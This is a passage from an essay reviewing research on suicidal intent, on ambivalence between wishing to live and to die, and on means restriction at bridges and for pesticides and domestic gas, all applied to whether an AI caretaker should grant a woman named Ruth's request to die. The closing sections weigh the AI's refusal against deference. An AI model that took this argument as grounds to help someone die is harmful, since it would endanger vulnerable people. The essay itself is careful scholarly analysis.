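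Faster attempts do tend to involve weaker intent. On the scale of suicidal intent that Deisenhammer and colleagues used, 77 percent of the slower patients scored in the upper half, compared with 31 percent of the faster ones. This difference is partly circular, because the scale counts premeditation and preparation as signs of intent. But the Houston interviews show a similar pattern. Among people who had not expected to die, 38 percent acted within five minutes of deciding, compared with 17 percent of those who had expected to. Simon and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that some fast attempts are responses to a quarrel rather than expressions of a real desire to die. The shortest intervals may therefore come disproportionately from people whose wish to die was weakest, which would make them a poor basis for conclusions about strong wishes. The fast attempts were still dangerous, and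 in Houston they caused injuries as severe as the slower ones did.

All of these findings rely on memory. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that someone who has survived an attempt may want to play it down or exaggerate it. Verwey, van Waarde and colleagues (2010) assessed 52 people in hospital after an attempt and again at home shortly after discharge. Ratings of intent barely changed, but the motives people gave had become less impulsive and more suicidal. People interviewed in hospital may therefore describe their attempt as more sudden than they would later.

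Cáceda and colleagues tested how people judged short intervals and found that time seemed to pass more slowly for those with more severe suicidal thoughts. If ten minutes feels like twenty, some people will overestimate how long they took, and the true intervals could be shorter than the published ones.

Simon and colleagues defend self-reports as the most direct evidence available, and note that the fast and slow groups were interviewed equally soon after the attempt, about five days on average. Fading memory is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between them. Both groups may still have misjudged the time.

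Researchers cannot ask people who died by suicide how long they had intended to die. Simon and colleagues suspect that fatal attempts are impulsive even more often than the attempts they studied, because investigations tend to classify most suicides as impulsive. The Harvard School of Public Health reports that a third of young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a break-up, in the previous 24 hours. But a recent crisis does not show that the wish to die was equally recent. Gibbons notes that even those closest to someone may know nothing of long preparations. An investigator who relied on relatives could therefore easily record a planned death as impulsive.

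### Asking people during a crisis

Researchers can avoid much of the memory problem by asking people how they feel at the time. In ecological momentary assessment, an app prompts participants several times a day to rate, for example, how strongly they want to die at that moment on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers show the wish rising and falling, including on days when nothing happens that would bring anyone to a hospital.

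In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues monitored 105 adults who had thought about suicide in the previous week, collecting 20,255 observations over 42 days. Elevated states of suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, although their frequency and duration varied widely between people.

The study also separated the desire to die from the intent to act on it. A person's intent helped to predict their later intent for the next two to three hours, while their desire helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours. Periods of high intent were also shorter than periods of high desire. Periods of high intent matter most for prevention, because that is when people are most likely to act. The argument about Ruth is about whether she really wants to die, so the findings on desire are more relevant to it, since a person may still wish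 to be dead after their intent to act has passed.

### Why the answer depends on how often people are asked

Coppersmith and colleagues prompted participants on two schedules, an ordinary one with prompts hours apart and a rapid one with prompts every ten minutes for an hour. Severe states of suicidal desire lasted an average of 9.5 hours when measured on the ordinary schedule and 1.4 hours when measured on the rapid one.

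An invented example shows how widely spaced questions can stretch an episode. Suppose someone alternates between wanting to die for about 1.4 hours and not wanting to for about 1.4 hours, and the app asks every four hours. By the time of the next prompt the person has usually changed state several times, so after one high answer the next is about as likely to be high as low. An analyst who treats neighbouring high answers as a single episode will find runs of two high answers on average:

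- 2 answers × 4 hours between prompts = an apparent episode of 8 hours

The calculated length is almost six times the episode's true length, even though every answer was accurate. Widely spaced prompts can also miss short episodes, so longer ones are overrepresented in the data.

Some of the study's estimates come from Markov-switching models, which treat a person as moving between a calmer state and a more suicidal one. The simplest version estimates the probability *p* of leaving the suicidal state between one prompt and the next. The estimated average duration is the time between prompts divided by *p*. With prompts every ten minutes and a 12 percent chance of leaving each time, that is 10 ÷ 0.12, or about 83 minutes. Because *p* cannot be more than 1, the estimate can never be shorter than the gap between prompts. If prompts were four hours apart, for example, the estimate would be at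 least four hours even if every episode lasted one hour.

The rapid schedule also has a limitation, because each burst of questions lasted an hour, which is shorter than the average episode. The researchers therefore had to infer how long episodes lasted from how often people's states changed. Their estimate of 1.4 hours is probably closer to the truth for rapid changes. Any duration quoted in hours should be accompanied by the interval between questions.

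### What recent monitoring has found

Averages across a whole group can hide people whose suicidal thoughts hardly ever stop. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2024), in *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, asked 82 Dutch adults about their thoughts four times a day for three weeks and found three patterns:

- Twenty people had frequent and intense thoughts, reporting active thoughts of suicide, or some intention to act on them, in 95 percent of their answers.
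- Twenty-seven people had thoughts that fluctuated strongly, with active thoughts in 34 percent of answers.
- Thirty-five people had milder and steadier thoughts, with active ones in 7 percent of answers.

People with frequent and intense thoughts had them almost all the time, although the intensity rose and fell, so "it will pass in a few hours" would be misleading for them. Suicide attempts during the following year were more common among people with either of the first two patterns than among those with the third, but only 36 participants had enough data for that comparison and only seven reported an attempt. An earlier study of 51 people found five patterns rather than three, so the number of patterns is not settled.

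*Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* (2025) covers a longer period. Its 14 participants filled in 3,253 surveys over about 11 months and reported suicidal thoughts 521 times. There were many reports in some months and few in others, so three weeks of monitoring could have fallen in the same person's best or worst period.

Thoughts of suicide can also continue after the emergency is over. *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* (Ryberg, Diep and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 Norwegian patients for the first ten days after discharge. Eight never reported suicidal thoughts, but the group as a whole reported them in 49 percent of answers, and the average intensity of these thoughts did not change. None of the measurements taken before discharge distinguished those eight from the others.

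Ten days may be too short for a decline in suicidal thoughts to appear. *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect* (Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues, 2026) followed 99 outpatients in Madrid for six months, all of whom had recently attempted suicide or needed emergency care because of suicidal intent. Their suicidal thoughts fluctuated a great deal, but the group's average did not fall significantly. This is some of the best evidence against assuming that a wish to die fades once the immediate crisis has passed. However, participants answered only about 29 percent of the questions, and a flat average could hide some people getting better while others got worse.

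The studies also differ in how much of the variance in answers came from changes within each person over time, rather than from differences between people. Within-person changes accounted for 83 percent of the variance in Madrid, but only 32 percent in Norway. Großmann, Lühr and colleagues' *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* (2026), which surveyed 51 young people in German hospitals seven times a day for a week, found 42 percent. Some of these adolescents hardly changed from one prompt to the next, while others fluctuated strongly. The Madrid figure may be high partly because the app rotated its questions, so that some of the apparent change came from the change of question. Suicidal thoughts do fluctuate, but in Norway and Germany most of the variation came from some people being consistently more suicidal than others.

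### Short episodes and lasting tendencies

A person can have short episodes of wanting to die and a tendency toward such episodes that lasts for years. *Modeling Suicidality with Multimodal Impulsivity Characterization in Participants with Mental Health Disorder* uses the clinical terms "suicide crisis syndrome" for a brief period of high immediate risk, which usually develops rapidly, and "suicidal behavior disorder" for a long-term tendency toward bouts of suicidal behaviour.

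A wish to die that lasts two hours can occur once or recur for years, as two invented cases show. Owen wants to die for two hours on the evening his business fails, and the wish never comes back. Marta's episodes also last two hours, but she has had one a week for ten years.

| Over ten years | Owen | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Number of episodes | 1 | 520 |
| Average length of an episode | 2 hours | 2 hours |
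| Total time wanting to die | 2 hours | 1,040 hours (about 43 days) |
| Share of the decade without the wish | more than 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Did the wish return within a month? | No | Yes, every time |

Owen's and Marta's episodes last equally long, so a study of episode length would not distinguish them. Like Owen, Marta spends almost 99 percent of her life not wanting to die, and a researcher who contacted her at a random moment would probably find nothing wrong. But because her wish keeps returning, it counts as persistent by a one-year standard, while Owen's counts as transient.

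The example also shows that "most wishes to die pass" can mean different things depending on whether episodes or people are counted. Owen and Marta have 521 episodes between them, and every one passes within two hours, but only one of the two people is free of the wish a month later. Marta has 520 of the episodes, so a data set that counts episodes will mostly describe people like her while seeming to support a reassuring conclusion about people like Owen.

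The difference hardly matters to a friend sitting with Owen or Marta on a bad evening, but it matters a great deal to a caretaker who argues that the wish to die will soon be gone. The caretaker is right about Owen's wish, but Marta's will return the next week.

A recurring wish does not necessarily reflect what someone values. Ten years of weekly migraines would not make pain one of Marta's values, and ten years of weekly suicidal episodes are a strong reason to look for better treatment. But because the wish keeps returning, the caretaker can no longer show that it is a mistake by pointing out that each episode is short. Marta might also ask to die on a calm day because she cannot face ten more years of this. Since she would be asking outside an episode, the length of her episodes would not indicate how long she will stand by the request.

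Ruth says she has thought about dying for a long time, and none of the intervals in the interview studies corresponds to that. Her caretaker could ask her several times a day how she feels, and would probably find that her desire to die rises and falls. If it asked every ten minutes, it might find shorter episodes even though Ruth had not changed. It would learn more by asking her, in the hours when the desire is weakest, whether she still wants her request granted.

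## Wanting to live and wanting to die at the same time

A person can want to live even when their wish to die has not weakened. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* quotes a young person's message to a text helpline: "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die." Researchers call this ambivalence. If Ruth also wants to live, her request expresses only part of what she wants, and her caretaker might conclude that granting it would be a mistake even if her wish to die lasts.

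### Where the idea comes from

In a 1957 study of suicide notes, the American psychologists Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow described an internal struggle between wanting to live and wanting to die. Shneidman later wrote that ambivalence "occurs in almost every case of suicide", a line quoted by Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*.

In 1977, Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck separately measured the wish to live and the wish to die in 106 patients in hospital after a suicide attempt. According to Teismann (2025), in *Schwierige psychiatrisch-psychotherapeutische Behandlungskonstellationen*, 53 were ambivalent at the time of the attempt, 43 had no wish to live and 10 had no wish to die. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had also been more intent on dying.

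Half is far less than "almost every case". Higher figures come from broader questions. In a survey that Teismann and his colleagues cite, 94 percent of suicidal people said they had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a figure of 85 percent among 888 people who had attempted suicide. Someone who debated this for years and then attempted suicide with no remaining wish to live would count as ambivalent in the survey but not in Kovacs and Beck's study. Teismann and his colleagues accept that such findings may not apply to people who died by suicide.

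Researchers also disagree about what "ambivalence" means. In a 2024 review, Teismann and two co-authors found 28 articles on suicidal ambivalence, published between 1977 and 2023, but no clear definition. Most writers use the word to mean that someone has both wishes. *Strategies to Stay Alive*, which reports on interviews, instead uses it for people who felt neither acutely suicidal nor invested in staying alive, which is closer to having neither wish.

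### What a single score leaves out

The main evidence on later deaths comes from Brown, Steer and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle*, who followed 5,814 psychiatric outpatients in Philadelphia for a median of 10 years. Clinicians had rated each patient's two wishes as absent, weak, or moderate to strong. The researchers scored these ratings 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the wish to live from the wish to die:

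| | No wish to die | Weak wish to die | Moderate to strong wish to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No wish to live** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Weak wish to live** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Moderate to strong wish to live** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Forty-four patients (0.8 percent) died by suicide. Each extra point on the index was associated with about 2.4 times the rate of suicide, and patients who scored 2 died by suicide at 6.5 times the rate of everyone else. Because there were so few suicides, the true value of that second ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15. The index still predicted suicide after the researchers accounted for age, earlier attempts, depression and several other risk factors. But 6.5 times a risk of under 1 percent is still an absolute risk of only about 5 percent.

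A score of 2 means a moderate to strong wish to die and no wish to live, so the patients at greatest risk were not ambivalent. If the caretaker took ambivalence as the sign of a mistaken wish, it would have no reason to doubt these patients' wish to die.

The zeros in the table show a weakness of the index. A patient with two strong wishes gets the same score as a patient with neither. A finer scale has the same problem. *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances* recommends that clinicians ask for a separate rating of each wish from 1 (no wish) to 10 (a very strong wish). Suppose two people, Nadia and Tom, answer as follows:

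| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to die | 9 | 2 |
| Wish to live | 8 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |
| Average, with the wish to live reversed | 6 | 6 |

Nadia is in turmoil, while Tom has almost no wish to die but no wish to live either. Subtraction makes them look identical.

The last row shows that averaging does not help. Some researchers turn the wish to live upside down, so that a high rating becomes a low one, and average it with the other items. With *D* for the wish to die and *L* for the wish to live, the average of the two is:

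- (*D* + 11 − *L*) ÷ 2 = 5.5 + (*D* − *L*) ÷ 2

Averaging a reversed wish to live with the wish to die gives the difference score on another scale. *Revisiting the Affect Regulation Model of Suicide Ideation* and *I'd Rather Be Alone*, which both track people several times a day, include a third item about suicide in this average. Nadia and Tom would still get the same score if they gave the same answer to the third item.

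A single score also doesn't show why a person has changed. Ruth's illness may have strengthened her wish to die, and her husband's death may have weakened her wish to live. Either change would raise the difference between the two wishes. But her grief may ease while her illness will not, so a caretaker trying to predict her wishes needs to know which wish has changed.

Studies that measure the wish to live and the wish to die separately suggest that the two behave differently. Oakey-Frost, Moscardini and colleagues (2023) measured both repeatedly in *The Temporal Dynamics of Wish to Live, Wish to Die* and concluded that it is useful to assess them separately. Ernst, Gemke and colleagues (2024) also treat them as distinct in *Ambulatory assessment of suicidal ambivalence*, tracking how each varies and relates to suicidal desire. *Desire for death and risk of suicide*, a study of 1,168 hospital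 patients, found that patients' ratings of their own suicide risk were still related to their wish to live after the wish to die was statistically removed from those ratings.

It is less clear which wish matters more. *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention* (Ventham and Coninx) cites the psychologist Craig Bryan's view that a missing wish to live drives suicidal behaviour more than a strong wish to die does. The Philadelphia results fit that view, but evidence over shorter periods suggests the opposite. *Dynamic association between suicidal ambivalence and suicide risk* (Fartacek, Fartacek and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,776 daily reports from 16 former psychiatric inpatients who had attempted suicide. Both wishes were related to how high participants rated their suicide risk that day, but only the wish to die and ambivalence predicted how that rating would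 change by the next day. Sixteen people are too few to settle the question, and the study measured their perceived risk rather than suicide attempts. *Torn between living or dying* (Höller and colleagues, 2024), a study of 308 patients admitted to hospital because they were suicidal, describes earlier findings on the two wishes as mixed.

Clinics can still use a combined score to identify patients who need more help, even if it doesn't explain what those patients want. In *Identifying outpatients with entrenched suicidal ideation following hospitalization*, O'Connor and Jobes report that an ambivalence index picked out the patients who had more suicidal thoughts over the following year, whereas a history of attempts did not.

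### How ambivalence ends before an attempt

Interviews suggest that many people attempt suicide without first resolving their ambivalence, so an attempt may not show whether the wish to die had become stronger than the wish to live. Galasiński and Ziółkowska (2024), in *The end of ambivalence*, interviewed 22 patients in hospital after a suicide attempt and closely analysed the 11 interviews in which people brought up their ambivalence unprompted. In these accounts, people stopped mentioning their doubts without saying they had resolved them, then described their actions with no mention of thinking.

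People who don't mention doubts when they describe a suicide attempt may still have had them at the time. Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, asked 15 people about a suicide attempt they had made in the previous three months. Thirteen described ambivalence before the attempt, and seven said they were still ambivalent during it. One woman said her doubts were "not resolved, just … silenced". Afterwards, ten were ambivalent, three were disappointed to have survived and two had realised that they wanted to live.

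The Iranian study was meant to test a model in which people push their ambivalence aside shortly before they act. Participants' accounts fit the model well, but this is only weak support for it, because the researchers, who included one of the model's creators, sorted the accounts into categories taken from the model. The accounts themselves are more informative, and they agree with the Polish researchers' finding that an attempt does not necessarily settle the conflict between wanting to live and wanting to die.

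There is good reason to interrupt a suicide attempt when someone has stopped noticing their doubts about dying, because they haven't resolved those doubts and interrupting gives them a chance to reconsider them. Teismann and colleagues say that a ringing phone or a few words from a passer-by can be enough to make the person aware of their wish to live again. Ruth, by contrast, can consider her doubts while she waits for an answer, and the caretaker can ask her about them.

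### From conflict to error

Suppose the caretaker does ask, and Ruth rates her wish to die at 9 and her wish to live at 8. The caretaker can tell from her answers that she is torn, but not which wish better represents what she wants. If her wish to live is a reason to doubt her wish to die, the reverse is also true. Had she decided to go on living, nobody would call that decision a mistake just because part of her wanted to die.

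The philosopher Harry Frankfurt took a harsher view of ambivalence, which he called an illness of the will. He argued that a divided person cannot fully endorse any choice, and compared holding two opposed desires to believing a contradiction. Even this view gives the caretaker little help. In a passage quoted by Ventham and Coninx, Frankfurt says that neither impulse has to weaken for the ambivalence to end, as long as the person becomes clear about which side they are on. Ruth could therefore rate both wishes highly and no longer be ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense, because the rating scales measure how strong her desires are, not whether she has taken a side.

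Ventham and Coninx also reject the comparison with contradictory beliefs, following the philosopher Justin Coates. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, but a person can have good reasons for two desires that cannot both be satisfied. Their example is Aoife, an academic who must move to Italy to advance her career but deeply wants to stay near her family and partner. If she felt no conflict, she would be overlooking something of value. Being torn also makes her think harder about both lives, so her choice may be more her own than one made on impulse.

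People are also torn about marriages and operations. A patient who is frightened of surgery and would rather not have it can still give valid consent. Michael Cholbi suggests in Uniavisen's *Ambivalence and Paternalistic Suicide Prevention* (2024), a summary of one of his talks, that observers easily confuse ambivalence with difficulty. A choice may be hard because there are serious reasons on both sides, and he thinks others have most reason to defer to the person's judgement in such cases.

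These comparisons are limited because death can't be undone, whereas Aoife can come home from Italy. Also, when two wishes are nearly equal, a small change in either could reverse the decision. Both points are reasons to check whether Ruth's choice is stable before acting on it, but neither shows that she has chosen wrongly.

Cholbi thinks the best case for intervening is that someone with depression may be unable to bring reasons for living to mind, or may give them too little thought. Stopping a suicide then works as a "speed bump" that allows time to consider them. A person can be missing this information without being torn between living and dying. *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness* gives a clearer case of error, a delusion that makes someone badly misjudge their own condition. The caretaker would have to find a defect like one of these in Ruth's thinking, and could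 not identify it from her ambivalence.

Suicide prevention practice also counts against treating ambivalence as a defect. Bryan recommends increasing ambivalence in people who feel driven to end their lives, because someone who is certain has stopped considering alternatives. If ambivalence were a sign of faulty judgement, a counsellor who awakened a wish to live in a determined person would be damaging that person's judgement. It makes more sense to say the counsellor has helped them see something they had lost sight of.

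### What a helper can do with a wish to live

The caretaker can reasonably reply that helping Ruth may not require showing that her wish to die is a mistake. She also wants to live, and a helper can act on that wish without overruling her. Teismann and his colleagues recommend that therapists first listen to a person's reasons for dying and take them seriously, then explore the reasons for living until the person can feel their force. Therapists can learn from the reasons for dying what treatment has to change, and from the reasons for living what the person can draw on in a crisis.

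People's reasons for living are often specific. In a list Teismann presents, 67 percent of people cited family, friends or responsibility to others, 58 percent cited plans for the future and 26 percent cited things they enjoyed. One of the men in the Iranian study said that caring for his elderly parents had repeatedly kept him from acting on suicidal thoughts. Some research suggests that suicidal thoughts decline faster when a person's crisis plan includes their reasons for living.

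Help of this kind probably works better because the person agrees to it. In Blog of the APA, Cholbi argues that people benefit more from help they cooperate with than from measures others impose on them. He also cites an analysis of more than 1,100 trials in which most treatments had only modest effects, so even help the person agrees to may not work well.

People can have reasons not to die without wanting to live. Eleven of the 15 people in the Iranian study gave reasons against dying, most often fear of pain or of committing a sin. A person held back only by fear may be no closer to finding life worth living. If Ruth hesitates because she is afraid of how dying will feel, the caretaker can conclude that she needs reassurance or comfort, but not that she wants to live longer.

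Being torn can also be exhausting, as six of the 15 Iranian participants described. In *Surviving moment to moment*, Bergmans, Gordon and Eynan (2017) interviewed eight women who had made repeated suicide attempts and who decided from one moment to the next whether to go on, without committing to life or death. A caretaker that strengthened Ruth's wish to live just enough to keep her undecided could leave her in this exhausting conflict for years.

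The caretaker would do better to ask Ruth what she hopes for when she wants to live. She might answer that she wants to sleep through the night and to have someone to talk to in the evenings now that her husband is dead. The caretaker could start helping with both the same day, without first deciding whether her request to die is an error.

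## What happened when means of suicide became harder to reach

Means restriction makes a way of dying by suicide harder to reach, either for a whole population or at one place. Unlike a passer-by interrupting an attempt, it works without anyone having to be there at the right moment or know who is in crisis. Its effect on total deaths also helps show how fixed suicidal intentions are. If people who intend to die will find a way whatever happens, they should turn to another method or place, which researchers call substitution, and total deaths should not fall. If many intentions pass before the person finds another route, total deaths should fall.

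### Counting the deaths that a restriction prevents

The number of lives saved depends on two quantities:

- deaths prevented = deaths avoided at the blocked route − deaths moved to other routes

Suppose 50 people a year die by suicide in a town, ten of them at one place. After the town builds a barrier there, nobody dies at that place, but four more people die elsewhere each year, so the barrier prevents six deaths a year. A study of that place alone would show a 100 percent fall in suicides, although the town's total fell by 12 percent.

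When a means of suicide is blocked, it is fairly easy to count how many fewer people die by it, but harder to count how many die by another means instead, because nobody can tell which of the people who died by other means would have used the blocked one. Researchers have to infer that number from changes in all other suicides, which may rise or fall for unrelated reasons.

In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, the broadest recent summary of the evidence, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. They concluded that several kinds of restriction work, but rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality.

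### Domestic gas in Britain

The best-known case is Britain's switch from a toxic domestic gas supply to a safer one, which the psychiatrist Norman Kreitman described in 1976. Suicides by domestic gas almost disappeared. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, gives suicide rates before and after the switch. Because these are rates, population growth does not affect the comparison.

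| For every 100 suicides at the start | England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | Scotland, 1962 to 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths by domestic gas | 36 | 44 |
| More deaths by other methods | 3 | 34 |
| Fall in all suicides | 33 | 10 |

In England and Wales, total suicides fell by nearly as much as gas suicides did. In Scotland, a rise in suicides by other methods offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides. The figure for England and Wales is uncertain, since the review also cites an analysis that put the rise in other methods there at 28 percent. A rise of that size would offset about 16 of the 36 deaths avoided, rather than 3.

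Some of the Scottish rise may not be substitution, because suicides by other methods might have become more common anyway. This clearly happened in Northern Ireland, where the total suicide rate rose by 4.3 per 100,000 between 1964 and 1988. Domestic gas accounted for only 2.1 per 100,000 in 1964, so even if everyone who would have used it had switched to another method, most of the rise in suicides by other methods would still need another explanation.

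The suicide rate in England and Wales fell by about 30 percent, but deaths by other methods rose. Some accounts of the British case leave out that rise. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for example, says that the national suicide rate fell by 30 percent with no compensating increase in other methods. Steeg and colleagues report that after similar changes in 13 countries, suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and stayed the same in three.

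The spread of new methods also provides evidence against complete substitution, the idea that people who intend to die will use whatever method is available. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which a new method spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Total suicides generally rose, though by different amounts in each period and for each sex, which would not be expected if the new methods had only replaced older ones.

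### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world in 1995, at about 47 per 100,000 people, and most of these deaths were from pesticide poisoning. *Prospective policy analysis* reports that the rate fell to 24 by 2005, during a period when the government was restricting the most hazardous pesticides. After further bans between 2008 and 2011, the overall rate fell by another 21 percent, according to *Suicide prevention through means restriction*. Suicides by other methods increased, but by much less than pesticide suicides fell. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites a later estimate that the suicide rate has fallen by 70 percent since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly because of pesticide regulation.

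*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found that switching to other methods varied by age and sex, as it had in England and Wales. An average for the whole population can therefore hide groups in which many people switched.

These results are strong evidence that restrictions save lives, but they do not show that fewer people acted on a wish to die. In *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, Rajapakse, Griffiths and Christensen (2013) report that non-fatal self-poisoning remained common while deaths fell. In one southern area, the non-fatal rate in 2002 was 315 per 100,000. They cite research attributing the decline in deaths to more people surviving because the available products had become less toxic. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides* reports that suicides in Western Samoa rose when one pesticide was introduced and fell when it was banned, but suicide attempts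 did not rise and fall with them.

Survivors' later behavior is better evidence that many crises pass. In the only prospective Sri Lankan study that Rajapakse and colleagues found, 4 percent of patients who received ordinary care attempted suicide again within 18 months. In the international review by De la Torre Luque and colleagues, one in five did, though the follow-up periods varied. Many of the Sri Lankan cases followed a quarrel and involved little forethought. But many of the studies did not record intent, so some of these people may never have wanted to die.

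### Barriers at bridges

Barriers at bridges and similar places greatly reduce deaths at the site itself. The most rigorous review that Steeg and colleagues examined combined 12 studies and found a fall of 91 percent, with a plausible range of 73 to 97 percent. Nine other reviews also covered such places, but all ten drew on just 22 studies between them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Effectiveness of partial restriction of access to means in jumping suicide* found that where barriers only partly blocked access, deaths fell at two bridges and did not change significantly at two others.

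What happens at neighbouring sites is less certain. One review found that suicides there rose by 44 percent. A later review, by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, found no significant increase, but its best estimate was a rise of 46 percent. Its data were compatible with anything from a 16 percent fall to a rise of more than 150 percent, so it could not rule out the increase found in the earlier review.

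The length of follow-up can also affect whether studies find substitution. In Toronto, Mark Sinyor and a colleague reported in 2010 that deaths seemed to have moved elsewhere after a barrier went up at one bridge. With more years of data, Sinyor and colleagues reported in 2017 that the apparent shift had not lasted. In Taiwan, by contrast, Steeg and colleagues note that some increases in other methods emerged only in the longer term after pesticide bans.

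*Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* reports that deaths at a bridge in Auckland, New Zealand, rose fivefold after a barrier was removed. They stopped once a new barrier was in place. But according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, the city's total number of suicides by jumping did not change. The barrier plainly prevented deaths at the bridge, but it is less clear that it prevented suicides overall.

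In Washington DC, the same review gives enough figures to work out the sum. After a fence went up at one bridge, deaths there fell from 3.7 to 0.2 a year, while deaths at the bridge beside it rose from 1.7 to 2.0:

- deaths avoided = 3.7 − 0.2 = 3.5 a year
- deaths moved next door = 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 a year
- deaths prevented, counting only these two bridges = 3.2 a year

This is good evidence that few people went to another bridge instead. The city's total also fell, from 76.4 to 71.6 a year, but chance could easily produce a difference that size. The fence could have prevented at most about 4 or 5 percent of the city's suicides, which is too few to detect reliably in the total. A study that finds no fall in a city's total is therefore weak evidence that a barrier didn't work.

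Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a single method across a whole region. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* did so in the Australian state of Victoria, and found that after a barrier went up at one Melbourne bridge, the statewide rate of suicide by that method was 65 percent lower than projected from earlier trends. The method's share of all suicides fell only from 4.6 to 3.6 percent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on whether those trends would have continued.

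### The Golden Gate Bridge net

A well-known recent case is the net at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, completed in January 2024. For decades, about 30 people a year had died by suicide there, Branch reports in the New York Times article *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore*.

| Period | Suicides at the bridge |
|---|---|
| Before the net | about 30 a year |
| 2024 | 8 |
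| 2025 | 4, none of them from June to December |
| Early 2026 | 1 |

The 2026 figure comes from early in the year. In November, Maxwell's *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge* (2026) still gave the total for 2025 as the most recent annual figure.

*Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) compared the net's first year with the period from January 2000 to July 2018. Suicides fell from an average of 2.48 a month to 0.67, or by 73 percent. With only eight deaths in that first year, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 87 percent. Adding the four deaths in 2025 gives 12 in 24 months, or 0.5 a month, about 80 percent below the earlier rate. Deaths had been declining since a peak in 2013, so the net may not account for all the difference.

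Fewer people may also be coming to the bridge in a suicidal crisis. Staff and others stopped 94 people in 2025, which Branch describes as about half the average before the net. But Shin and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 99 a year from 2000 to mid-2018 and 173 a year during construction, so the number halved only in comparison with the construction years. These counts also depend on how many staff are watching and how readily they step in, so a lower count may not mean that fewer people came in crisis.

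In September 2026, two US senators cited the bridge's results in proposing federal grants for barriers elsewhere (Maxwell, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*). The results are a good reason to build more barriers, but a fall in suicides at one site does not by itself show that the region's total fell. Shin and colleagues could not test whether deaths had moved to other places or methods, or whether San Francisco's overall suicide rate had changed. We therefore cannot conclude from the difference between 30 deaths and 4 that the net saved 26 lives. Complete substitution is unlikely, though, because Seiden found that most people stopped at this bridge did not die by suicide during his follow-up.

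In *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%*, Rodríguez (2026) quotes a man who survived an attempt at the bridge and believes that people will find other ways. But a psychologist in the same report says there is little evidence that people tend to switch. The Scottish gas figures and the rises at neighbouring bridges suggest that some people do, but most of the evidence is against the idea that nearly everyone does.

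### Why someone may not try another way

Some, but not all, of the people who survive because of a restriction have stopped wanting to die. The main assumption behind means restriction, according to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, is that it may delay an attempt until the period of high risk passes. This is plausible because many survivors report a short interval between deciding and acting, so even a brief delay could outlast some people's intention to act.

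Other people may still want to die but find the remaining options too difficult or frightening. Small obstacles can matter. Steeg and colleagues report that after Britain limited the pack sizes of a common medicine in 1998, five of six studies found 11 to 31 percent fewer hospital admissions for self-poisoning with it. The effect on deaths was mixed. The Golden Gate Bridge, Highway and Transportation District's *Suicide Deterrent Net* says the net is meant to be painful to land in, so fear of injury may keep some people away. Someone who stays away for that reason has not necessarily decided that life is worth living.

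Chance also plays a part. A person may attempt suicide by another method and survive, as many people in Sri Lanka did, or may meet someone who helps before finding another opportunity.

Two invented towns show why deaths alone cannot separate these explanations. Each town blocks a route by which 100 people would otherwise have died:

| What happens to the 100 people | Northam | Southam |
|---|---|---|
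| Die by suicide another way | 20 | 20 |
| Attempt suicide another way and survive | 10 | 20 |
| Still want to die but make no attempt | 10 | 50 |
| No longer want to die | 60 | 10 |

The restrictions prevented 80 deaths in each town, so a study of death records would show the same result for both. Both towns have good reason to keep the restrictions, since those 80 people are alive and can still get help. But Northam is the only town where most of them have stopped wanting to die. The main population studies counted deaths, so they cannot show which town is more typical.

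The evidence on means restriction therefore shows that many people do not turn to another method, but it cannot show what any one of them would have wanted after careful thought. It also concerns suicides and suicide attempts, so it applies less directly to a request like Ruth's.

### A barrier and a refusal

A bridge barrier interferes with people much less than an AI caretaker that refuses Ruth, though the caretaker might compare itself to a barrier because both prevent deaths without asking the person's permission. Many people who approve of barriers would hesitate to let an AI refuse Ruth, and this difference makes their position consistent.

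A bridge barrier is the same for everyone, so the engineers who build it do not have to decide whether anyone's wish to die is a mistake. Someone who thinks some such wishes are reasonable can still support the barrier. The caretaker, however, refuses Ruth because of what it has concluded about her. It could refuse everyone instead, but then it would also refuse people whose wishes it had no reason to doubt.

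A barrier also does little harm to the people who cross, though it costs money and may spoil the view, whereas refusing Ruth leaves her living with the pain she has asked to escape.

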